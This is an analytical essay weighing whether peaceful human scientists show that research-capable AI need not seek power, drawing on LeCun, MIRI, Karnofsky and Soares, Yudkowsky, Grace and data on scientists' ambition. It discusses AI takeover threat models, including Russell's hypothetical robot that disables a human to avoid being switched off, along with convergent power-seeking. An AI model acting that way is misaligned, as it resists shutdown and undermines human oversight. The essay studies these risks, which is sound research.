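# Human scientists as evidence that AI capable of research need not be dangerous

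## The argument and the claim it answers

Human researchers have built the atomic bomb, read the human genome and worked out quantum mechanics, and they have not used those abilities to take over the world. Some people infer that an AI system able to do research at that level need not be dangerous to humanity either. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made a version of this argument in October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. According to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), he told the Financial Times that if great intelligence brought with it a wish to dominate, Albert Einstein and his fellow scientists would have become rich and powerful, but they were neither.

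LeCun had made a longer case four years earlier in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019), written with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They described intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so on their account the goal has to come from something else. People associate intelligence with dominance, they argued, because it helped our primate ancestors win status and mates. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and no urge to rule. As support, they pointed to Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males, who are no cleverer, fight over mates.

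LeCun has kept to this view. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that the most intelligent people are mostly not the ones who want to lead. He expects machines to surpass humans in every domain but humans to keep setting the agenda, because engineers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member", as quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was still unworried after recent incidents with rogue AI agents.

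LeCun's two lines of thought are in some tension. The Einstein remark treats scientists as evidence about AI, which only works if AI resembles them, but his point about evolution is that it does not. One could combine the two by arguing that if people become harmless scientists despite the drives evolution gave them, a machine without those drives should be safer still. But evolution also gave scientists sympathy, fear of punishment and a wish for approval, and a machine that lacks the urge to dominate might lack these as well.

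### Why research might require planning

In his remark, LeCun disputes the idea that intelligent things want to dominate. Many people who worry about an AI takeover instead argue that large-scale research requires a system that pursues goals, and that pursuing almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power, whether or not it wants power for its own sake.

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) gives a careful version of the part about research. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies catastrophic risk from AI. The paper is about transformative research, meaning research on the scale of the atomic bomb, the Human Genome Project or a cure for cancer. This requires more than research capability, which is the ability to produce new, correct and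 useful scientific or technical results on problems with no known method.

Their argument starts with how someone would specify such a task. A person can bake a cake by following a recipe that gives every step, but nobody has a recipe for curing cancer. People can specify only the result in advance, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen call such tasks outcome-oriented. Very few of the enormous number of possible action sequences lead to success.

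Research also runs into varied obstacles that nobody can list beforehand. A designer of a fusion rocket has to test the steel and, if it is bad, renegotiate with the supplier or find another. A mathematician may have to invent a new formalism to explain a result. A biologist has to sort through a messy debate about which data are real before deciding which experiment is worth doing. The successful responses have in common that they lead to the wanted result, and the more varied the obstacles, the harder it is to describe the responses in any other way.

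Barnett and Gillen therefore argue that a system that reliably succeeds cannot depend on a store of ready-made responses, for two reasons. First, working out a response to every possible obstacle in advance would take a huge amount of computation, most of it wasted, whereas working out responses only as obstacles arise takes far less. Second, stored responses fail when a new class of obstacle appears, while a system that keeps pursuing the outcome can at least try to find another way to reach it. They also argue by induction that a system that has overcome a hundred varied obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome the next one of roughly the same kind.

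The behaviour they arrive at is consequentialist planning: searching over possible actions and picking those predicted to bring about a wanted outcome. It is a strong form of agency, which means having goals and pursuing them over time by choosing actions for their effects, and which comes in degrees. Barnett and Gillen also give a formal definition. Let *a* stand for a system's early actions, *s* for a short stretch of later states of the world, and *g* for whether the system achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

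MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another, and ε is a small number. In words: once an observer knows how things turned out, learning how the system got there adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. A cured patient is a cured patient by whatever route. A constraint on conduct, such as "don't kill", has the reverse property. Once an observer knows what the system did and the circumstances at the time, the later outcome adds almost nothing about whether the system kept to the constraint.

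An agent can pursue a goal and still obey constraints, as a chess player does when aiming for checkmate using only legal moves. Barnett and Gillen do not claim that a capable researcher must act "by any means necessary", and they treat goal-directedness as a spectrum. They worry that simple constraints leave loopholes. For example, a ban on explicit falsehoods still lets a speaker mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

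Barnett and Gillen use human beings as an example of approximate planners, who often give up before they succeed but are still "consequentialist enough to radically reshape our world". So on their account, scientists illustrate the claim that research needs planning rather than refute it.

I think their case is strongest for a system that does nearly all of a large project. Their yardstick is an AI that speeds up human research thirtyfold, which would leave people doing about 3% of the work. The case is weaker for systems that do pieces of a project, and they accept that an AI that writes relatively simple code can be safe. The human examples also count against it here, because thousands of people have worked on cancer for decades and none of them needed to hold the whole plan in mind.

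### When a planner is dangerous

The danger comes from the plans that planning tends to produce, not from planning itself, and particularly from convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun when LeCun shared the 2019 essay online. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves the exchange.

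Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off first, but the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p* (the result is Russell's, though the notation is not). The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

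Zador answered that a robot would face a considerable risk of retaliation unless it were omnipotent. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the robot's objective. Both answers can be included in the same calculation. Let *q* be the chance that people stop the robot because it pressed the button, and *c* a penalty that the designers attach to pressing it. Pressing the button then yields 1 − *q* − *c*, so the robot presses it only if *p* exceeds *q* + *c*.

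The two added terms correspond to external constraint and internal restraint, and much of the argument about scientists depends on the difference between them. External constraints, like *q*, are things outside an agent that prevent or deter misconduct, such as law, rivals or lack of means. Internal restraint, like *c*, is an agent's own unwillingness to do harm even when it could get away with it. External constraint weakens as an agent becomes more powerful, because fewer people can stop it, but internal restraint need not weaken if somebody has managed to instil it. Russell doubted that designers could write the right objective in advance, and pointed to Facebook, which had maximised clicks and later had to stop.

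Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Nate Soares of MIRI agreed on a more general test, which Karnofsky (2023) records in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Under this test, an AI is dangerous if it meets all three of the following conditions. It is powerful enough to disempower humans if it aimed to. It aims at convergent instrumental subgoals, perhaps only as a side effect of aiming at something else. And it does not reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions, meaning actions that any overseer would immediately call unintended and harmful, such as designing and deploying a bioweapon. They abbreviate a near-equivalent phrase, "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", as POUDA.

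This last condition sets a low bar. An AI can avoid obviously dangerous actions without deeply sharing human values, and "reliably" covers only the situations the AI will actually meet. The condition is still hard to specify, because developing a toxic chemical may be outrageous in one laboratory and routine in another.

A human scientist counts as harmless by this test for more than one reason. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a human researcher has some of the instrumental subgoals and is very good at avoiding obviously dangerous actions. They concluded that a fully faithful imitation of such a person should be safe. But an individual scientist also lacks the power to disempower humanity, and would count as harmless for that reason alone. So an observer who sees scientists behave well cannot tell whether the cause is their skill at avoiding dangerous actions or their lack of power.

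Karnofsky and Soares disagree about whether a real training process would produce the faithful imitation. They discussed imitation training, in which an AI is trained to predict or reproduce what particular people would say or do. In their hypothetical case, developers scale up the language model GPT-3 about a thousandfold and then train it a little further to act exactly as a chosen researcher would. Soares expects the AI to learn the goal-pursuing habits well before it learns dependable restraint, because people display those habits everywhere and because even a selfish person usually refrains from murder for selfish reasons. An AI could therefore predict most decent behaviour without learning decency. Karnofsky put Soares's confidence in this view at around 85%. He thinks it possible but much less likely, partly because he suspects that a system can do excellent research while being unreflective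 and rather dumb in other ways.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in these exchanges lays the argument from scientists out in full. Written as premises, it runs:

1. Human scientists do transformative research.
2. They do not seize power, and few try.
3. What holds them back is not peculiar to human circumstances.
4. AI of comparable research ability would resemble them in the relevant respects.

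So such AI need not be dangerous.

"Need not" is a weak phrase with three possible readings, ranging from a bare possibility to a forecast, and how much the conclusion matters depends on which one is meant. Here "seize power" is the extreme case of power-seeking, which means trying to gain control over people or resources beyond what others have granted.

Premise 1 is the safest, though scientists mostly did this work in large groups. The Einstein remark is weak evidence for premise 2, since one famous physicist cannot show how ambitious scientists are in general. In an exchange published in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo pressed LeCun on a related point, that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that he knew plenty of brilliant problem-solvers, himself included, who had no desire to be anyone's boss. Both can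 be right, since many scientists can be unambitious even if ambitious people run the world.

LeCun has said little in defence of premise 3, and some of what he has said counts against it. In the 2019 debate he explained good human conduct by upbringing, laws that deter stealing through the threat of punishment, and the desire for social acceptance. None of these automatically applies to an AI. He answered that machines will be easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. That may be true, but then the safety of AI depends on the engineers, and the example of Einstein no longer plays a part in the argument.

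LeCun does not defend premise 4 by assuming that AI will be passive. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that the models of the time could not plan, but his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that can. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) describes "world models" that predict what will happen next and use those predictions to choose the best actions. This is close to what Barnett and Gillen mean by planning. LeCun and his critics therefore agree on more than the Einstein remark suggests. They disagree about whether people can give a planner the right goals and limits.

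Opponents make two main replies. One is that outside conditions hold scientists back. A physicist who wanted to rule the world would face police, rivals, colleagues who refuse to help and a lifespan too short for the job. This challenges premise 3, because an AI might face weaker versions of these obstacles or none at all. A later reviewer of Karnofsky's account went further and guessed that plenty of humans would abuse unlimited power in ways catastrophic for nearly everyone else. The guess has no data behind it, but it is hard to check against ordinary scientists, who have never had unlimited power.

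The other reply is that human ambition is itself agentic. Scientists who change the world raise money, recruit people, fight for laboratory space and plan around setbacks because these things serve their goals. A commenter under *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong about LeCun's views, made the same point about business. He had run several companies without ever wanting to dominate anyone, and thought people seek money and power mostly as a means to other things. This reply challenges premise 2 to the extent that the premise suggests scientists have no drive towards influence and resources.

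A defender can accept the second reply and keep premise 2 as a claim only about conduct, that scientists plan and compete for resources but do not seize power. This version seems better to me because it no longer requires research without agency. But it relies more on the later premises, because if scientists are already ambitious and able to plan, something else must keep them harmless, and an AI would need to have that too.

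## What harmless scientists can and cannot prove

People who point to harmless scientists may be making any of three claims. The first is that scientists are an existence proof that a mind can be capable of research without being power-seeking. The second is that they provide a base rate, because they are a large sample from which to estimate how often capable researchers turn dangerous. The third is that they are a template, and engineers should build AI that resembles them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

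### What is possible and what training tends to produce

A single excellent scientist who would turn down power is enough to disprove the claim that research capability always brings power-seeking. Good conduct alone does not quite prove that such a scientist exists, since people may behave well only because they lack power. But it would be odd to doubt that at least one researcher among millions would turn power down, so the claim is almost certainly false.

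Most pessimists do not claim that every AI capable of research must be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, discussed the point with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in September 2021. In the transcript, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that there is "very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He sketched a system that might manage part of this by proving one hard theorem. It would memorise a vast number of shallow proof patterns and search through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He later added that much of his concern was about "what happens first", especially if powerful AI arrives while its makers still use something like current machine learning.

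Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work, and thinks people who had it could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He sees the danger as nobody having the textbook, and people having to get the most important attempt right the first time with the techniques they have.

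Yudkowsky's claim is therefore about what training tends to produce. Ngo asked why dangerous general minds should be common among the minds that gradient descent could yield (gradient descent adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score). Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that a search usually finds one set of overlapping patterns that handles all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. He compared this to learning to drive, saying that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones.

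Harmless human scientists do not prove that an AI capable of research would be harmless, because a different process produced them. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on two of the differences. Human genes cannot pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn it again, and our ancestors spent their days surviving instead of solving maths problems. Ngo concluded that an AI at Einstein's level in science should be much easier to build than one at Einstein's level in seizing power, because evolution did very little to fit human brains for science and a good deal to fit them for things like taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky accepted the literal statement "in a certain broad sense", but thought Ngo would overestimate how far anyone could push an AI's scientific ability without also giving it the ability to seize power, because Ngo did not know what the two abilities have in common.

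Like LeCun's point about evolution, this optimism depends on AI being unlike people, so human scientists are not a representative sample of future AI. They can still prove that a mind capable of research need not be dangerous.

### Scientists as a template

If a harmless researcher is possible, engineers could try to build one modeled on human scientists. Premise 4, that AI of comparable research ability would resemble scientists in the relevant respects, would then be something engineers have to make true. Karnofsky and Soares disagreed about whether training would produce a faithful enough copy.

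Engineers who want to make AI as safe as human scientists must know which features to copy. If scientists are harmless because they are unwilling to do harm, engineers need to reproduce their motives. But if scientists are harmless mostly because police and rivals restrain them, even an exact copy of a scientist's mind would lack most of what made the scientist safe.

People also disagree about how closely an AI must resemble a human scientist to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the pessimists' fear that contemporary machine learning will produce a "tangle of strange, inhuman drives" that lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training but to catastrophe once the system becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. The essay grants that this concern has real force, but treats it as less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AI of intermediate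 capability. If that is right, an AI could be safe without being much like a scientist, and the human template would be one good design among several.

### What the absence of takeovers is worth

The base rate is the most persuasive of the three claims at first sight, because it seems to rest on so much data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a short version in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026): "The physicists are not running the world." He used it to argue that power comes mainly from authority and trust, which let a person get many others to cooperate, and much less from skill with abstract ideas. He did not deny that an AI could be power-seeking. A bolder version would be that none of the millions of capable researchers who have lived has taken over the world, so the risk from any one capable researcher must be tiny.

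*Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021) cites a UNESCO figure of 7.8 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2013. The number of scientists then rose by about 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*. Together the two figures give just under 9 million.

Suppose that 1% of those 9 million scientists, or 90,000 people, would seize power if they could. The rival hypothesis is that none of them would. The lack of takeovers favors one hypothesis over the other only to the extent that it is more probable under that hypothesis. It is certain if no scientist is willing, but if 1% are willing, its probability depends on their chance of success.

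Let *N* be the number of researchers, *w* the share who are willing and *s* the chance that a willing one succeeds over a career. The expected number of takeovers is

λ = *N* × *w* × *s*

and if the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of seeing none is about e^(−λ). With a one-in-a-billion chance of success, λ is 9,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.000000001, or 0.00009. The table starts with an observer who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities.

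| Chance of success for each willing scientist | Expected takeovers | Probability of seeing none | Belief that 1% are willing (was 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.00009 | 0.99991 | 49.998% |
| 1 in 90,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | about 10⁻³⁹ | practically 0% |

In the top row, the observer learns almost nothing from the peaceful history. Even if every researcher on Earth wanted to rule the world, the expected number of takeovers would rise only to 0.009, and the observer's belief would fall only to 49.8%. In the bottom row, the same history is overwhelming evidence that far fewer than 1% of researchers are willing to take over.

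Nobody knows the true value of *s*, and the figures here are only illustrations, but for an ordinary chemist it must be far closer to one in a billion than to one in a thousand. History constrains only the product of *w* and *s*. With 9 million researchers and no takeovers, that product is below one in 3 million, with about 95% confidence. This bound fits equally well whether scientists have great opportunities to seize power but no desire to, or want power but have no chance of seizing it.

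Scientists' lack of even failed attempts to take over the world is weaker evidence that they are harmless than it seems, because a person with a one-in-a-billion chance of success has little reason to try. Katja Grace makes this point in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She wants some good romance, and taking over the universe would help if it took no effort, but it would take so much that the idea is laughable as a step towards almost any human goal. Grace suggests that an AI might not bother for the same reason, though she treats how much easier the job would be for an AI as an open empirical question. Scientists' lack of attempts may therefore reflect the difficulty of gaining power as much as a lack of interest in it.

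The relevant sample is also smaller than the total. Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) explains that the UNESCO figures cover the social sciences, the humanities and the arts as well as natural science and engineering. If one researcher in a hundred does transformative research, the relevant sample is 90,000 people, 900 of whom would be willing to attempt a takeover. Even if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the expected number of takeovers would be 0.9, and the probability of none would be 41%.

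Some pessimists raise the same difficulty about AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critique of MIRI, summarises MIRI as arguing that developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it cannot cause a disaster, and that the AI will later have options it never had in training, such as control of military technology. The critique does not accept MIRI's whole case, but this part has the same structure as the chemist's example, because in both, good behaviour without the opportunity to do harm is weak evidence of behaviour with that opportunity.

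Scientists' conduct is informative only where they had a real opportunity to seize power. The few who have held high office or controlled dangerous weapons are far stronger evidence than the millions who have not. But even if historians found thirty scientists with a real chance of seizing power and none had taken it, the true rate at which such scientists seize power could still be nearly one in ten. There is more evidence about smaller kinds of power, since scientists often have a good chance of dominating a department or a funding committee, but restraint there may not carry over to larger stakes.

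### A person or an organisation

The calculation above counts individual people, who rarely do transformative research alone. Grace notes for AI Impacts that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that adding the mathematician John von Neumann "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She thinks people who expect an AI slightly smarter than a person to outdo such a project are confusing what a human does with what a society does, and are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She compares Alice, a stone age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans because of other people's accumulated discoveries.

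The argument from scientists shifts between communities and individuals. Premise 1, that scientists do transformative research, is true mainly of communities working over decades, while Premise 2, that they do not seize power, is most convincing about individuals. The shift is easy to miss because the word "scientists" covers both.

Premise 4 is fairly believable for an AI comparable to one good scientist, because such an AI would depend on colleagues, equipment and shared knowledge just as a person does. Grace expects its work to be sold like other work, with the proceeds going to the AI's owners, and notes that people may not grant it the rights and positions through which humans gain influence. But this AI could do only a small part of a project the size of the Manhattan Project, so its harmlessness would be little evidence that an AI able to carry out the whole project alone would also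 be harmless.

More capable AI has to be compared with an organisation, and organisations have a worse record. One example comes from Patel. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain set up a global empire. Patel uses this to argue that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways. But these harmless inventors also contributed to a country that conquered others, so their harmlessness was no guide to what the country would do.

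Grace is more reassuring about organisations. She takes the standard argument for an AI catastrophe and substitutes corporations for AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and have abilities far beyond any individual's, yet people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. One respondent, in *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that corporations are not the most powerful human organisations, since the governments of the United States and China are much larger and stronger. The objection seems right. Governments have fought wars of conquest and killed millions of people, and although none has taken over the world, their history is not evidence that power-seeking is rare.

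Grace also considers why corporations might be less dangerous than the standard argument implies. One possible reason is that they consist of humans, who can rein them in to some degree. People in a company or a weapons laboratory can refuse to take part, or resign. A single AI doing the same work would have no such people inside it, and running many copies of one model might not provide the same check. An AI could therefore match an organisation's output without having its internal checks.

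The right unit of comparison varies by field. In mathematics, a problem may be slightly too hard for the best person alive and therefore too hard for all of humanity, so the first AI to solve it would be only a little better than the best mathematician. LeCun's example of Einstein is a fair comparison there, but much less fair for a cure for cancer, which takes trials, factories and thousands of specialists.

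In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their time on what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a feat large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky thinks this takes superintelligence, because otherwise people could do it now. If he is right, no scientist or community of scientists has comparable ability, so their conduct is not direct evidence about an AI that could perform such an act.

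Premise 4 is therefore a modest claim about an AI that works as one researcher among many, but a much stronger claim about an AI that replaces the whole research community. Defending the stronger claim requires showing that an individual scientist's restraint would survive in something with the power of a state, and very few scientists have ever had that much power.

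## Whether scientists seek power

Few scientists have had a chance to take over a country, so whether they seek lesser forms of power is better evidence of what they want. Scientists compete for control of laboratories and fields of research. Some run companies or enter politics, and a few have built weapons that could change the balance of power between states.

### Ambition in the laboratory

Much of the evidence about scientists' ambition comes from personality tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, by the psychologist Gregory Feist (1998), was the first statistical review of half a century of research on the creative personality. It used data from 83 studies, according to *In Search of the Creative Scientific Personality* (Grosul, 2010), a master's thesis that Feist supervised.

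Those studies used many different questionnaires, so Feist assigned every scale to one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. He then compared scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists. He measured each gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores.

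Feist concluded that creative people, whether scientists or artists, are more ambitious, dominant and hostile than others. In *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak lists several of the effect sizes for more creative scientists compared with less creative ones. More creative scientists scored higher on dominance (*d* = 0.53). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average creative scientist is more dominant than about 70% of less creative scientists, although the two groups overlap a great deal. Creative scientists also scored higher on self-acceptance (0.69) and extraversion (0.39). But the largest difference on Matuschak's list was in tolerance (0.77), which measures how far people accept beliefs and values unlike their own. That is not what we would expect of people who want to rule over others.

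*The Language of Creativity*, a later article, splits extraversion into sociability and dominance, and describes creative people as high in dominance and low in sociability. Such a person may insist on getting their own way in the laboratory but be bad at winning over voters, generals or shareholders. If power depends mostly on getting many others to cooperate, as Patel argues, some scientists may be harmless because they are unsociable, even if they want control.

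These results make it hard to defend premise 2 as a claim that scientists lack ambition, but they do not show that scientists seek power. Dominance scales mostly measure confidence and assertiveness in everyday dealings, so someone who argues hard in seminars and wants to lead a research group could score highly. Success might also make scientists more confident, in which case the personality difference would be partly a result of good research rather than a cause of it.

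The findings on hostility are less settled. Grosul surveyed 145 scientists in the United States and found that the more creative ones, as measured by publications and citations, tended to score lower on psychoticism, a trait that combines aggression, impulsiveness and hostility. Comparisons of scientists with other people also suggest less hostility than comparisons among scientists do. *Scientists' personality, values, and well-being* reports only one significant personality difference between scientists and non-scientists, which was that the scientists were more open to experience. But the two groups totalled only 50 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in agreeableness.

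Most of this research is also old. Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* and again found creative scientists high in dominance and ambition and low in agreeableness. They noted that most of the scientists studied worked in the twentieth century and called for new tests on people other than older white men.

Job choices are useful alongside questionnaires because they show what scientists will give up. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers each. He compared the offers each person had received, because the best candidates tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which makes comparisons between people misleading. Offers that let scientists do and publish more of their own research paid less.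 This held when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it depended on comparing offers in this way.

Many scientists give up money for science. But publishing also brings reputation, and reputation brings grants, posts and influence, so a biologist who takes a lower salary in order to publish may be seeking status. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, which measured how much extra pay they would want for a job that restricted publishing. The answers varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to advance knowledge wanted more compensation than those who valued it mainly as a way to get jobs. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. Curiosity therefore seems to be a motive for many of them, and perhaps a stronger one among the more able, although the survey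 did not measure the wish to control other people.

### Firms and parliaments

LeCun's remark about Einstein implies that the cleverest people are not in charge. Sweden is a good place to check this, because for decades its army tested nearly every young man at 18 or 19, before university or work could affect the results.

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues linked these tests to tax and election records in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Their data cover more than 200,000 people who stood for parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. The test scores cover men born between 1951 and 1980. The army scored cognitive ability, which the economists treat as close to IQ, from 1 to 9, with the middle fifth of men scoring 5. Psychologists then interviewed the men who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership potential on the same scale, based on their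 social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

Politicians were, on average, cleverer than the people they represent. Men in general averaged 5.1 on the cognitive test, while candidates who lost council elections averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The average member of parliament scored higher than roughly 80% of men. So intelligence is related to power, at least in Sweden.

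However, the cleverest people were not in charge. Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other professions in a smaller sample, which is why the figures for politicians differ slightly from those above:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
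| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The academic economists scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the members of parliament on the cognitive test and about two fifths of a standard deviation lower on leadership. Dal Bó and colleagues write, "Academics are smart, but lack leadership". The economists also earned about two thirds as much as the members of parliament and little more than a quarter as much as the heads of large companies. This fits LeCun's picture fairly well, though the academics in the table are social scientists, and physicists or biologists might score differently.

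Renée Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the same army tests to study chief executives. Their sample contained 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom 26,000 were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. They looked at cognitive ability, the psychologists' ratings, which they call noncognitive ability, and height, which earlier research had linked to earnings and leadership. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) was above 83% of men in cognitive ability and above 92% in noncognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability.

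The three traits together are a better guide, and they put the median large-company chief executive in the top 5% of men. Each trait is weighted by how well it predicts becoming a chief executive, which gives 58% to noncognitive ability, 31% to cognitive ability and 12% to height. But more than 60,000 other men had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive, and only a third of men with such strong traits had gone into management. Among the men with better traits, more than 100 times as many were in lower-level management as were running large companies.

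Their figures imply that the sample included only about 145 large-company chief executives, about half of whom were in the top 5% of men on the three traits combined. A man in the top 5% was therefore roughly 20 times as likely to run a large company as a man in the other 95%, but his chance was still only about one in 800. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as ordinary men, but the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium, measured on a logarithmic scale.

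Ability therefore helps people reach the top, but explains little about which of the many able people get there. Connections, luck, experience, the small number of top jobs and people's preferences must account for much of the rest, though researchers disagree about how much preferences matter. In a Science Norway article on the chief executives study, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that many of the cleverest people may not think the job is worth the pressure and uncertainty. In the paper itself, they argue more cautiously that preferences alone cannot explain the pattern, because so many men with strong traits chose management and still did not reach the top.

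Neither study can show what the academics would do with power if they had it. The army tested only men, both studies describe a stable democracy, and they count only positions that people reach legally. The studies support LeCun's observation that the cleverest people mostly do not rule, but they do not show whether those people would like to.

Intelligence is also an imperfect stand-in for research ability. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 children with very high IQs and followed them for decades. Grosul points out that they did well in school and in their careers but were relatively uncreative, and that Terman's tests had excluded two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez. Both men later sought influence outside the laboratory. Shockley founded a semiconductor company and misused his authority there, though on a small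 scale, managing it so harshly that eight of his best employees left together in 1957 to start a rival. Alvarez lobbied for the hydrogen bomb.

### Scientists close to the levers

Individual histories are weaker evidence than registers, because people remember scandals and rarely record refusals. But they include the few scientists who had a chance to do something large.

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, is the clearest case of a scientist seizing control of a field. With Stalin's support, he became head of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. In 1940 the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and one of Lysenko's main opponents, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's leadership had approved his doctrine, and Soviet institutes dismissed geneticists or forced them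 to recant. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Khrushchev fell in 1964.

Lysenko wanted power and knew how to get it, but he was a poor scientist whose main claims were false. Vavilov was a much better researcher but lost to him. Their conflict supports the view that research ability and the ability to gain power are different, one of the ideas behind LeCun's argument. It also suggests that a research community may be unable to protect itself from one determined member with a powerful patron.

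The physicist Edward Teller is a harder case because he was very capable and very ambitious. He kept pressing for the United States to build a hydrogen bomb after a government advisory committee under Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme in October 1949. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Teller then helped find the design that worked, campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, and later directed it. In 1954 he testified against Oppenheimer at the hearing that ended with Oppenheimer losing his security clearance.

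People still disagree about whether Teller's campaign made the world safer or more dangerous. Under the definition used here, though, it was not clearly power-seeking, because he argued his case to officials who had the authority to refuse. A defender of premise 2 can therefore count him as a scientist who stayed within the rules. But the outcome was a much more destructive weapon, so scientists can have enormous effects without taking power that others have not granted them.

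In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor that had access to secret designs for enriching uranium. He broke the rules by taking the designs home, and used them to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme. A network he ran later sold similar technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 he confessed on television and said he had acted without his government's permission. He later withdrew the confession, and it remains unclear how much the Pakistani army knew. If he did act alone, he gave several states a path to nuclear weapons without any government's authorisation, for some mixture of money, prestige and politics.

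Khan gained power by copying and selling methods that other people had developed, so his case is better evidence about access than about research capability. The same is largely true of the scientists in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult led by Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher. The cult ran for parliament in 1990, lost badly, and then organised itself as a kind of shadow government with its own ministries. It recruited graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine, and some of them made the nerve agent that members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

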